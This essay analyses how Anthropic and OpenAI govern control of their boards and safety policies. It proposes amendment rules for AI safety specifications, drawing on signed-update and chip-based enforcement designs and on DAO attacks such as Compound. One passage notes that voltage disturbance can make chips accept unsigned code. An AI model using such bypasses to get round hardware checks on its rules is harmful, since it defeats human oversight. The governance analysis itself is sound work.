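Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of Claude and ChatGPT, both raise money from investors who want a return, but promise to put their missions first. Each has a guardian that chooses most or all of its directors. Anthropic designed its guardian in 2023 and gave its founders a controlling vote when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI's guardian is the nonprofit it began as. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired the chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

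### Five kinds of shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus that the company filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
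| F (one share) | A company whose members are seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the general vote, which the founders' share decides, fills the other three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a reading of the final prospectus, points out that the founders' majority therefore does not let them choose the whole board. A hostile buyer who bought all of everyone else's Class A shares could not elect a single director while the Class F share lasted.

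The founders and the trust also need each other's cooperation to amend the charter. The trust chooses most of the board, which has to propose any amendment, and the founders hold most of the general vote, which has to approve it. Public shareholders cannot pass an amendment that the founders oppose, and they can block one that the founders support only if it triggers a separate class vote.

Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. The number needed for a majority falls as founders leave, so with three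 left, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Reuters, which saw an early copy of the filing, reported the requirement as three founders "or their successors". If departing founders can name successors who count towards the three, the share could remain in force after all the founders it was meant for have left.

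The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. These figures imply that the seven together own about 10 percent of roughly 17 billion shares. After the gifts they would own about 2 percent and still control the general vote. This may help protect a safety rule, because they would keep only 2 cents of each dollar the company earned by loosening it. They would still have other reasons to loosen it, such as wanting to stay ahead of OpenAI. The usual objection to unequal votes also applies, since they would bear only 2 cents of each dollar the company lost through a poor decision.

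Anthropic's staggered board begins only when the Class F share ends. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the directors will then form three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. While the trust keeps its four seats, the stagger adds little, because a buyer with all the Class A votes could win only the other three. The stagger would matter much more if the trust also lost its share. The seven directors would be divided into groups of two, two and three, so a buyer would need to win two annual elections to reach four seats.

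The filing requires Anthropic's directors to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the Class T share. This protection is limited because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue its directors for neglecting that purpose.

### The trust's empty seats

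Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures" where its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. At Carlsberg, by contrast, an outside academy picks the foundation's directors.

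By October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth position was vacant. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the filing lists that field first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism has some force, but trustees who choose directors need good judgement about people at least as much as technical knowledge, and they can take technical advice.

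The trust has also been slow to use its main power. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, which brought its appointees on the board to four. Another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on October 7. The trust's appointees were then three of the six directors, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it had the right to choose, and this required no action by any founder or investor.

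Several terms that might limit the trust are secret. The charter refers to a voting agreement that the trust has joined, and loops thinks this agreement may bind the trust when it chooses directors. The charter also requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it takes some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to object through their directors. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

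Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors to oversee nominations, but a company controlled by a single holder can opt out. The trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which the company used to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on the nominating and governance committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so a founder learns in advance who may join the trust, which is supposed to be independent of her.

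Employees vote on contested trust appointments. They are a better check than the founders alone, because there are thousands of them and many joined for the mission. But they work for the founders, and most own shares whose price depends on the company's growth.

### Who can override the trust?

From the beginning, Anthropic gave its shareholders a way to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls this power a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. Using it requires a supermajority that grows over time, because the company would gain experience with the trust and need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

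*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site with automated fact checks, gives the figures from an earlier charter. Holders of 75 percent of the voting power could amend the trust until November 2025, when the threshold rose to 85 percent. Both figures excluded the trust's own share and non-voting preferred stock. Separate majorities that included the founders' stock could also amend the trust, but investors could not use this route if the founders opposed them.

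By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the override. As loops reads the charter, the only related clause left allows the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, which requires the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October.

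| Period | Known way to override the trust | Could outside investors do it without the founders? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | 75 percent of voting power, or a route through founders' stock | Only if the founders had no more than 25 percent of the votes |
| From November 2025 | 85 percent of voting power, or a route through founders' stock | Only if the founders had no more than 15 percent |
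| September 2026 | None in the charter; possibly one in the unpublished trust agreement | Unknown |
| After the listing | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | No, if the Class F share counts towards the threshold |

If the trust agreement still has an 85 percent threshold and counts the Class F share, investors cannot meet it alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. If the threshold counts only Class A shares, investors would need nearly every share the founders do not hold. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company, Google 13.4 percent and the charitable fund about 5 percent, but none of them has ordinary votes. That leaves about 67 percent of the shares to vote, and the founders' 10 percent of the company is about 15 percent of those. At 95 percent turnout, opposition from just over 10 percent of the voting shares would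 defeat the investors, and the founders hold more than that.

So investors almost certainly can't remove the trust over the founders' objections. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The power to override the trust has in effect moved from investors, who might want more profit, to the managers whom the trust's directors supervise. This protects the trust from an outside buyer but leaves it more exposed to the current managers.

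### The five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company and chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a vote on the board, and investors had no formal power to replace its members.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed without Altman. He returned as chief executive, and three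 of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

OpenAI's directors lost because the company's value lay mostly in people who were free to leave. No investor outvoted the directors and no court overruled them. Circon's board had a similar weakness when it could not hold its sales force together during a takeover fight, but its directors survived. Voting rights protect a guardian against other voters, but no corporate takeover defense would have kept OpenAI's engineers from leaving. OpenAI's experience is also a reason for caution about the employees' vote at Anthropic, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff chose the chief executive over the guardians.

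### A bid for the nonprofit's assets

By early 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, and it had to compensate the nonprofit for what the nonprofit would give up. On February 10 a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who by then ran a competitor, offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

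Musk's group could not turn its bid into a hostile takeover, because the nonprofit had no shareholders to appeal to. But the bid put a public price on control, which made a much lower figure hard to defend to regulators, who had to be satisfied that the nonprofit would receive fair value. Musk said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion.

The episode also drew attention to the risk that, once the conversion gave the business shareholders with ordinary votes, a later bidder could try to buy a majority. According to press reports that month, OpenAI considered both a poison pill and special votes that would let the nonprofit override large investors. A pill would have protected OpenAI from bidders its board disliked, but it would not have held the board to OpenAI's mission.

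OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint all of its directors. That goes further than Anthropic's arrangement, since someone who bought all the other shares still could not appoint a director. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions, including by halting a model's release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

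These are strong powers on paper, and public officials watch the Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust. Its weak point is its independence from the company. When the new structure took effect, the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who sat only on the Foundation's. The company directors who might want to release a model were therefore nearly the same people who, as Foundation directors, could appoint or dismiss them. The overlap was greater than at Novo Nordisk, where one person chairs both the foundation and the company.

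### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of such guardians usually predict that they will give in to pressure for profit, which comes from a company's need for capital, partners and staff. Anthropic, for example, had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year after September 2026, so its directors would find it expensive to hold back a product. Google and other suppliers own non-voting shares, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent.

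Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept this criticism but add the opposite danger. Investors can reward a manager for profit because they can measure it. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, so nobody can tie guardians' pay to how well they pursue it. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for poor performance. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". These guardians may hurt investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

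Their two examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023. Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, but the company's owner made those sales permanent. At OpenAI, they argue, the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake in the name of safety. Altman returned in a stronger position, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Fried told Fortune that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone", and that the directors are hardly more constrained since the 2025 restructuring than they were in 2023.

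The account of OpenAI depends on why the directors dismissed the chief executive, and the evidence on that is mixed. A law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. But the new board commissioned the review, and directors who cannot trust a chief executive's word have a safety problem whether or not they call it one. Still, if the main issue was candour, the episode is less an example of zealous guardians than of directors who acted without preparing staff or investors. The investors did well in the end, since OpenAI was worth several times as much two years later.

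Fried and Reiter recommend that investors look for a "kill switch", a power for a large majority of them to dismiss the guardians. They suggest that this power may be why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They also concede that guardians whom investors can dismiss have less power to protect the public. They expect little benefit to society from guardians at only one or two developers, because competitors without guardians will take the business that a guarded company declines.

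### Two failures and one switch

The sample is very small, a limitation stated in the paper. Only three companies meet its definition, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both ran into serious trouble. Two such arrangements would both fail by chance one time in four if the failure rate were 50 percent, and about one time in twenty if it were only 23 percent. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked for two decades before it broke down, so it is a qualified failure.

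The definition does a lot of the work too. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because they see those guardians' missions as closely aligned with investors' interests. Yet Hershey's trustees gave up a sale that would probably have made shareholders much richer. Counting Hershey would support the claim that guardians can cost investors money. Counting the Danish foundations would weaken the claim that they usually end in disaster. The paper makes a convincing case that double trouble can happen, but can't say how often. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes that the paper covers.)

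A kill switch also seems unlikely to have helped the mission in either case. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so it could have used a switch to dismiss the independent directors as soon as they made an inconvenient decision, such as opposing the closure of the Vermont factory in 2008. At OpenAI, investors who wanted Altman back would have used the switch to replace the directors, and he would have returned a little sooner. The switch would clearly have benefited investors in both cases. The argument that it helps the mission has to be that guardians who know investors can remove them will choose their fights more carefully, and Anthropic's few quiet years are weak evidence for that.

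*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues, in contrast, that the public has no grounds for confidence in the trust if shareholders can rewrite it without the trustees' agreement and nobody outside knows how many shareholders that takes. The trustees might also give in without a vote if they knew that one was likely to succeed. The post also raises the concern that the trust agreement allows long-standing shareholders to enforce it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the charter, reports an independent opinion that this is an ordinary feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. Its author had not verified that opinion.

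Both the case for the switch and the fear of it depend on the threshold. At 60 percent, a few large funds could dismiss the trustees over one delayed product, while at 85 percent they would need to persuade almost everybody. Fried and Reiter published in May 2026, before outside reports had described the Class F share. Since the listing, investors have probably lost the power that Fried and Reiter described, and there is now little reason to fear an investor revolt. A disagreement with the founders is now a more likely threat to the trustees. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement, as loops asks.

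### Changing the rules without changing control

All of these arrangements concern who sits on the board. The companies' safety rules are in policy documents separate from the charter and bylaws, so they are easier to amend than either.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, states what safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Its early versions committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Under those versions, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

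In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version, which dropped the promise to pause on its own. The company now separates the steps it will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors carried on. The new version also added duties, including regular public reports on risk. The October filing is consistent with this position. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow development only together with the rest of the industry.

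Whether this was capture depends on what the old promise was for. If it was meant to bind Anthropic when competition made safety a commercial disadvantage, the incumbents removed it just as it began to matter. Kaplan argues that the promise assumed other developers would make similar ones, and they did not. This is a serious argument, because a rule that rests on a false assumption ought to change. But it came from people with a commercial interest in the answer, and the procedure did not require agreement from anyone without such an interest. Nobody had bought the company or won a proxy fight, and the trust had yet to fill its fourth board seat, so even perfect anti-takeover defenses would not have prevented the change.

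Since then, the trust's right to elect four directors has given it more influence over such a vote, at least when the seats are full. That influence is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they disliked a new version of the policy, they could advise against it or replace their directors, but they could not edit it themselves.

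OpenAI has a similar gap. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards against severe risks, has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. An internal advisory group recommends changes, the company's leadership decides on them, and the safety committee can step in afterwards.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is closer to a safety specification, although it is written in ordinary language and no verifier can prove that a model obeys it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, harm minimisation and faithfulness to what people intend, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models need judgement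 in situations their instructions don't cover. The models are to exercise that judgement within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

A good argument for the change is that a long list of rules cannot anticipate every case. But broad values are harder for outsiders to check. A tester can show that a model broke a rule against a particular kind of answer, but the company can defend almost any behaviour as "care". The company also writes and interprets the values, and can rewrite them without asking its shareholders. The Foundation's committee could stop a release it thought unsafe, but to block a change of wording, it would have to treat the change as a safety decision. Whether it is one is hard to judge when a long reorganisation mixes changes of style and substance.

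*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, asks who at Anthropic keeps the authority to slow or stop its next model, and whether anyone would notice if they used it. On June 12 the US government had ordered the company to suspend its two most powerful models, and the commentary points out that outsiders could not easily tell this from a pause the company had chosen. It would be even harder for the public to know if the trust's directors had argued for a pause and lost, or had never raised the matter, because the same products would have gone on sale in either case.

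## Applying the defenses to amendments of an AI safety specification

Anthropic and OpenAI use corporate devices to protect control of their boards, but they change their safety rules through ordinary internal decisions. A developer could apply the same devices to the rules themselves, so that an amendment takes effect only if designated people approve it. *Governable AI* (2025) sketches how a machine could enforce this. In its design, the component that enforces an AI system's rules loads a new version of them only if that version carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The design can also require signatures from *M* of *N* authorised people. If anyone alters the rules after signing, the signature no longer matches and the component rejects them.

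*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes building a similar check into AI chips. An extra processor would monitor what the chip is doing and accept new rules only after enough stakeholders, chosen in advance, had approved them. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes possible approvers ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The choice of approvers matters more than the cryptography, because if the owner holds the only key, a valid signature shows only that the owner wanted the change.

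Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to rewrite the rule for accepting later updates, so people who gathered enough approvals once could permanently lower the requirement. Delaware law prevents this by requiring the same supermajority to change a supermajority clause, and a chip's approval rule would need the same protection. An attacker could also bypass the rule without any approvals. On some existing devices, disturbing the voltage during the signature check can make the device accept unsigned code. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a casing that permanently disables the chip if somebody tampers with it.

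### Five devices as amendment rules

The table adapts five corporate defenses into rules for a council that approves amendments. The veto and the supermajority already appear in published designs for governing AI. The other three are inferences from the corporate record, and no evidence from AI specifications supports them.

| Amendment rule (corporate model) | Input | Output | Failure it invites | Basis |
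|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms for approvers (staggered board) | The date each approver's term ends | Only a third of the seats open each year | Bad approvers also keep their seats, and can go on amending | Inference |
| Limit on gathering approval power (poison pill) | The number of approvers that one person or linked group controls | Votes above the limit do not count | Whoever defines "linked" or grants exemptions can favour an ally | Inference |
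| Extra votes for a safety body (dual-class shares) | Each vote, and whether the voter belongs to the safety body | The body's votes count several times | A captor can concentrate on a few powerful voters | Inference |
| Guardian with a veto but no power to propose (golden share) | An amendment that the council has passed | The amendment takes effect or lapses | The guardian blocks needed repairs, or approves everything | Published designs |
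| Supermajority (supermajority rule) | The number of valid approvals | The amendment takes effect only at or above the threshold | A small block can stop a repair or demand a price for it | Published designs |

A rule that limits how much approval power one party can gather has to specify which ties between approvers count. A poison pill is triggered by share ownership, but approvers hold no shares, so the rule has to be based on who employs them, pays them or can dismiss them. Disclosed ties are a safer basis than parallel conduct, the test that failed at Williams. The developer's own staff should also count as a linked group, since the developer is well placed to gather approvals.

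The penalty's effect also depends on how the amendment threshold is set. Suppose a nine-member council needs six votes to amend, and no group may cast more than two. A group of four then has only two valid votes, which makes it harder for the group to pass an amendment. It can still block any amendment, because the other five members are one vote short of six. If the threshold is instead two-thirds of the valid votes, only seven votes are valid and five are enough, so the cap limits the group's power to block amendments as well as to pass them.

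Extra votes can make capture easier. Suppose three of the nine members come from an independent safety body and have three votes each, while the other six have one. There are 15 votes in all, and a two-thirds rule requires ten. The six ordinary members can't amend anything without the safety body, as intended. But the safety body needs only one ally, so a captor has to win over only four people, instead of the six needed if each member had one vote.

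A veto without a power to propose avoids this problem, because a captured guardian can freeze the specification but can't loosen it. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body proposes changes to definitions and safeguards, and each member of an executive council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design that would have a similar effect in hardware. Two blocs of countries that distrust each other would each supply a checking processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. The drawback of giving both blocs a veto is that either could presumably stop the chips.

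Drafters also have to decide whether a guardian's silence counts as consent or refusal. Treating it as consent removes the protection whenever a seat is empty or a guardian is inattentive. If silence counts as refusal, vacancies block amendments, and whoever controls appointments can block them on purpose by leaving seats empty. Vacancies do happen in practice. A seat that Anthropic's trust could fill stayed empty for about five months.

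Aarne and Petrie discuss supermajorities as an alternative to consensus among designated approvers. They also consider updates that expire, as under a sunset clause, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback. Expiry changes who gains from a deadlock, because a minority that can block renewal can return the rules to the baseline without winning a vote. This tightens the rules if the baseline is stricter than the current ones and loosens them if it is laxer.

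### A nine-member council

Suppose a nine-member council can amend the specification with six votes and renews three seats each year. An attacker who wins every appointment needs two renewals to get those six votes, just as it takes two elections to win control of a staggered corporate board. Staggering delays the attacker by a year on average, compared with renewing all nine seats every year.

Raising the vote threshold lengthens the delay only when an attacker then needs another renewal. Because three seats change hands at a time, an attacker needs two renewals whether an amendment takes four, five or six votes. Requiring seven votes means the attacker needs a third renewal, which adds a year, but it also lets any three members block an amendment.

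The delay is the same for anyone who starts without seats, whatever their motives. If the specification contains a mistake that none of the nine members is willing to correct, the mistake stays in force until reformers have won every appointment in two renewals. A developer that already has three sympathetic members needs only one renewal, provided that none of their seats is up, and a developer with six can amend the specification at once.

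Whether the extra year is worth having depends on how much capture it prevents and how much error it prolongs. Staggering is worthwhile if

*c* × *s* × *H* > *e* × *M* × *T*

On the left, *c* is the yearly chance that a captor starts winning appointments, *s* is the share of those attempts that the extra delay stops, and *H* is the total harm from a successful capture. On the right, *e* is the yearly chance that reformers find a serious mistake that the sitting members refuse to correct, *M* is the harm the mistake does each year, and *T* is the number of extra years it stays in force, which is one here. The figures in the table are illustrative.

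| Case | Expected loss from capture avoided | Expected cost of keeping errors longer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% × 30% × 1,000 = 6 | 10% × 40 × 1 = 4 | Staggered terms |
| Mistakes are twice as common | 6 | 20% × 40 × 1 = 8 | Yearly renewal of all seats |
| Few people watch the council, so the delay defeats only 5% of attempts | 2% × 5% × 1,000 = 1 | 4 | Yearly renewal of all seats |
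| The typical mistake is an overlooked hazard that costs 100 a year | 6 | 10% × 100 × 1 = 10 | Yearly renewal of all seats |

A council probably has the most influence over *s*. Delay defeats a captor only if somebody notices the first round of appointments and can win the second. Unlike a hostile bidder, who has to announce its offer, someone can fill a council with allies without announcing it. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that an AI constitution should change by a defined and traceable procedure, never by silent edits, and should show who wrote it and for whom. Publishing each approver's ties and each proposed change would serve that aim and make the extra year more useful.

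The formula leaves out captures that the delay deters or postpones, and counting them would favour staggering. It also leaves out captors who already hold six seats, whom staggering protects from removal. For a developer worried mainly about its own future leadership, the second omission could outweigh everything on the left-hand side.

### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

An overlooked hazard and an unduly strict rule are both mistakes, but waiting a year to correct them has different consequences. This is a reason to let a council tighten the specification more easily than it can loosen it. The rule needs an exact test of which is which. If *S* is the old specification and *S*′ the new one, the change tightens when

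*S*′ ⇒ *S*

which means that any behaviour satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. In the DNA-screening example, adding a family of viruses to the forbidden list tightens the specification, and removing one loosens it. Lowering the permitted level of risk also tightens it.

Under this test, tightening amendments can never add up to a loosening, however many a council passes, because if *S*₂ implies *S*₁ and *S*₁ implies *S*₀, then *S*₂ implies *S*₀. A rule that sorted amendments by size would lack this protection, because a captor could divide a large change into small ones.

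Many amendments tighten some rules and loosen others. If an amendment adds one family of viruses to the list and removes another, neither version implies the other. The safe default is to require the higher vote. Proposers who want to avoid it for the uncontroversial part can split the amendment. They first adopt a version that requires both *S* and *S*′, which is a tightening, and then seek the higher vote to drop the parts of *S* they dislike.

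For a specification written in formal logic, software can search for a proof that the new version implies the old one. The software may miss a proof that exists, so proposers should have to either supply a proof or win the higher vote. For rules in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, people have to judge whether a change strengthens or weakens the rules, and whoever appoints those people gains power over which vote threshold applies.

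The comparison also has to hold the world model fixed, because editing the model can let more systems pass even if the specification stays the same. Changes to the world model should therefore need the higher vote, unless their proposers can show that every system that passes under the new model would also have passed under the old one.

Lowering the threshold for tightening slightly, to five votes, would not help reformers overcome unwilling incumbents on the nine-member council, because they would still need two renewals. A three-vote threshold would require only one, but letting three members tighten the rules permanently would give a small minority a great deal of power. As a compromise, three members could impose a restriction that lasts until the next yearly renewal. By then, reformers who keep winning appointments would have the six votes to make it permanent.

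#### How a captor can use tightening

A stricter specification isn't necessarily safer. A captor could forbid AI systems from sending records to outside auditors, perhaps in the name of privacy. The new version implies the old one, so it passes the test, but it hides whatever the captor does next. A developer could also exclude its competitors by adding a technical requirement that only its own products meet.

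At the extreme, an amendment could make the specification contradict itself. A contradiction logically implies every statement, including the old specification, so this change also counts as a tightening, but no system can satisfy a contradictory specification. Members with the power to tighten could therefore shut down every system the specification covers, including the one that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and then demand concessions in exchange for their votes to restart them.

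If such a change is permanent, the higher threshold for loosening rules protects it. Suppose tightening a rule takes five votes and loosening one takes six. A captor with five seats passes the ban on sharing records, then loses one seat at the next renewal. The other side now holds five seats to the captor's four, but it can't repeal the ban because repeal counts as loosening and takes six votes.

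An expiry date limits the damage a bad emergency change can do. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change certain limits immediately, including the amount of computation allowed in training an AI model, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. This is sensible, but the clause also lets the head loosen limits, and it doesn't prohibit reissuing a change that has lapsed.

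The three-vote restriction has a harder problem. If a majority can lift it early, incumbents unwilling to address the overlooked hazard will do so, and the hazard will remain. If a majority can't, three captors can obstruct useful systems for up to a year. No vote count avoids both problems, so the choice depends on which does more harm. Some matters, such as auditors' access to records, could be off limits to temporary restrictions. Aarne and Petrie suggest a related idea when they describe the baseline rules as a "bill of rights" as well as a fallback.

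Some chips already have a one-way update rule, but it checks only whether an update is newer, not whether it is stricter. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, under which a device accepts only software with a higher version number than the one it has stored. This stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness. But the device would also accept a looser specification with a higher number, and a council that wanted to return to an earlier version would have to reissue it under a new number.

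### Evidence from organisations that run on code

Blockchain organisations have already tried several of these devices against real attackers, with large sums at stake. A blockchain is a digital ledger that many computers keep in sync, and it can run programs as well as record payments. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people use tokens that anyone can buy to vote on changes to such programs. In many DAOs, the code carries out approved changes automatically.

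In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined the rules of 48 large DAOs and reviewed an earlier list of 28 attacks on DAOs. They judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16 of the attacks. In ten of those 16, the attacker had acquired enough tokens to pass a harmful proposal. Five of the ten failed because a trusted party vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out.

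This is the most direct evidence in favour of a guardian with a veto, though ten cases are few and the list leaves out attacks that a veto deterred. A veto holder may also fail to act. At Yuan Finance, the person or group with veto power did not cancel the malicious proposal, and the attack succeeded. At another organisation, Venus, a majority of the votes cast would have handed over the treasury, but the vetoer cancelled the result. Most people would approve of that decision, but the same power could defeat a majority that had bought no votes and only disagreed with the vetoer.

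#### The attack on Compound

In July 2024, Compound, a lending service, had no one who could veto proposals. Attackers had bought about 564,000 tokens over four months through 29 accounts and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. They made three hostile proposals, and fewer people voted against each successive one. Members of Compound's forum thought the attackers held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number. The third proposal received 82 percent of its votes in favour in the last 34 minutes and passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Compound later appointed a vetoer.

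Some DAOs have rules against surprise votes near the end of voting. Three extend voting by two days if turnout reaches the required minimum late, and another, Lido, accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day. An AI council could easily adopt either rule. Pahari and colleagues found seven organisations that still had all of Compound's weaknesses: buyers could vote immediately, and there was no protection against late votes and no oversight.

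In an earlier, more reassuring study of votes at Compound and three other DAOs from 2020 to 2022, Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, calculated that an outsider would have needed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tokens to change most results. They assumed that nobody else would change their vote. But the Compound attackers borrowed some of their votes and waited until their opponents had lost interest. Falk and colleagues also found that the three or four largest voters could decide almost every vote by agreeing among themselves, so the expense of buying tokens gave little protection against a few insiders.

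#### Delays and locked tokens

About half of the 48 DAOs vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of these carry out an approved change with no delay, and the others wait one to three days. The delay gives users who dislike a change time to withdraw their money, but it can protect the organisation from a bad decision only if someone has a veto to use in that time.

Locking tokens has a better record against outsiders. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 of the same 48 DAOs require voters to lock their tokens, some for a week or two and others for up to four years. None of the 15 has suffered an attack by someone who bought votes. Locking makes an attacker keep tokens that will lose value if the attack does damage. The group is small, and most DAOs without locks seem to have avoided such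 attacks too, but the explanation is convincing.

Locking also moved power to new insiders. Many holders didn't want to give up the right to sell for years, so they handed their tokens to intermediaries that lock them permanently. In exchange, the holders get a tradable token that pays a share of the profits but carries no vote. At the time of the study, one intermediary held 53 percent of the voting power at Curve, and others held 57 percent at Angle and 65 percent at Balancer. This separates control from most of the financial stake, as the founder's shares do in a dual-class company.

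For a safety council, the nearest equivalent would be a waiting period before new approvers may vote to loosen the specification. This is again an inference. The wait would stop anyone from suddenly buying influence, but approvers who found the restrictions tiresome might delegate their votes to a permanent secretariat, which would then become a target for capture.

#### Cardano's three bodies

Cardano, a blockchain with its own currency, ADA, has a formal constitution and combines several of the devices. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, describe how it works. (Talmon is affiliated with IOG, one of the companies that founded Cardano.) A new constitution needs approval from three groups:

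- delegates who vote on behalf of ADA holders, with 67 percent of the active voting power;
- the operators who run the network, with 51 percent;
- a constitutional committee whose members serve fixed terms, with more than two-thirds of its members.

Each committee member has one vote, so an investor can't gain influence over the committee's decisions just by buying more ADA. The other two groups can dismiss the whole committee with the same 67 and 51 percent, but every change that needs the committee's consent must then wait until those groups elect a new one. An attacker therefore gains nothing immediately by removing the committee, whereas Magnum ended up with a friendlier board at Ben & Jerry's after most of the independent directors had gone.

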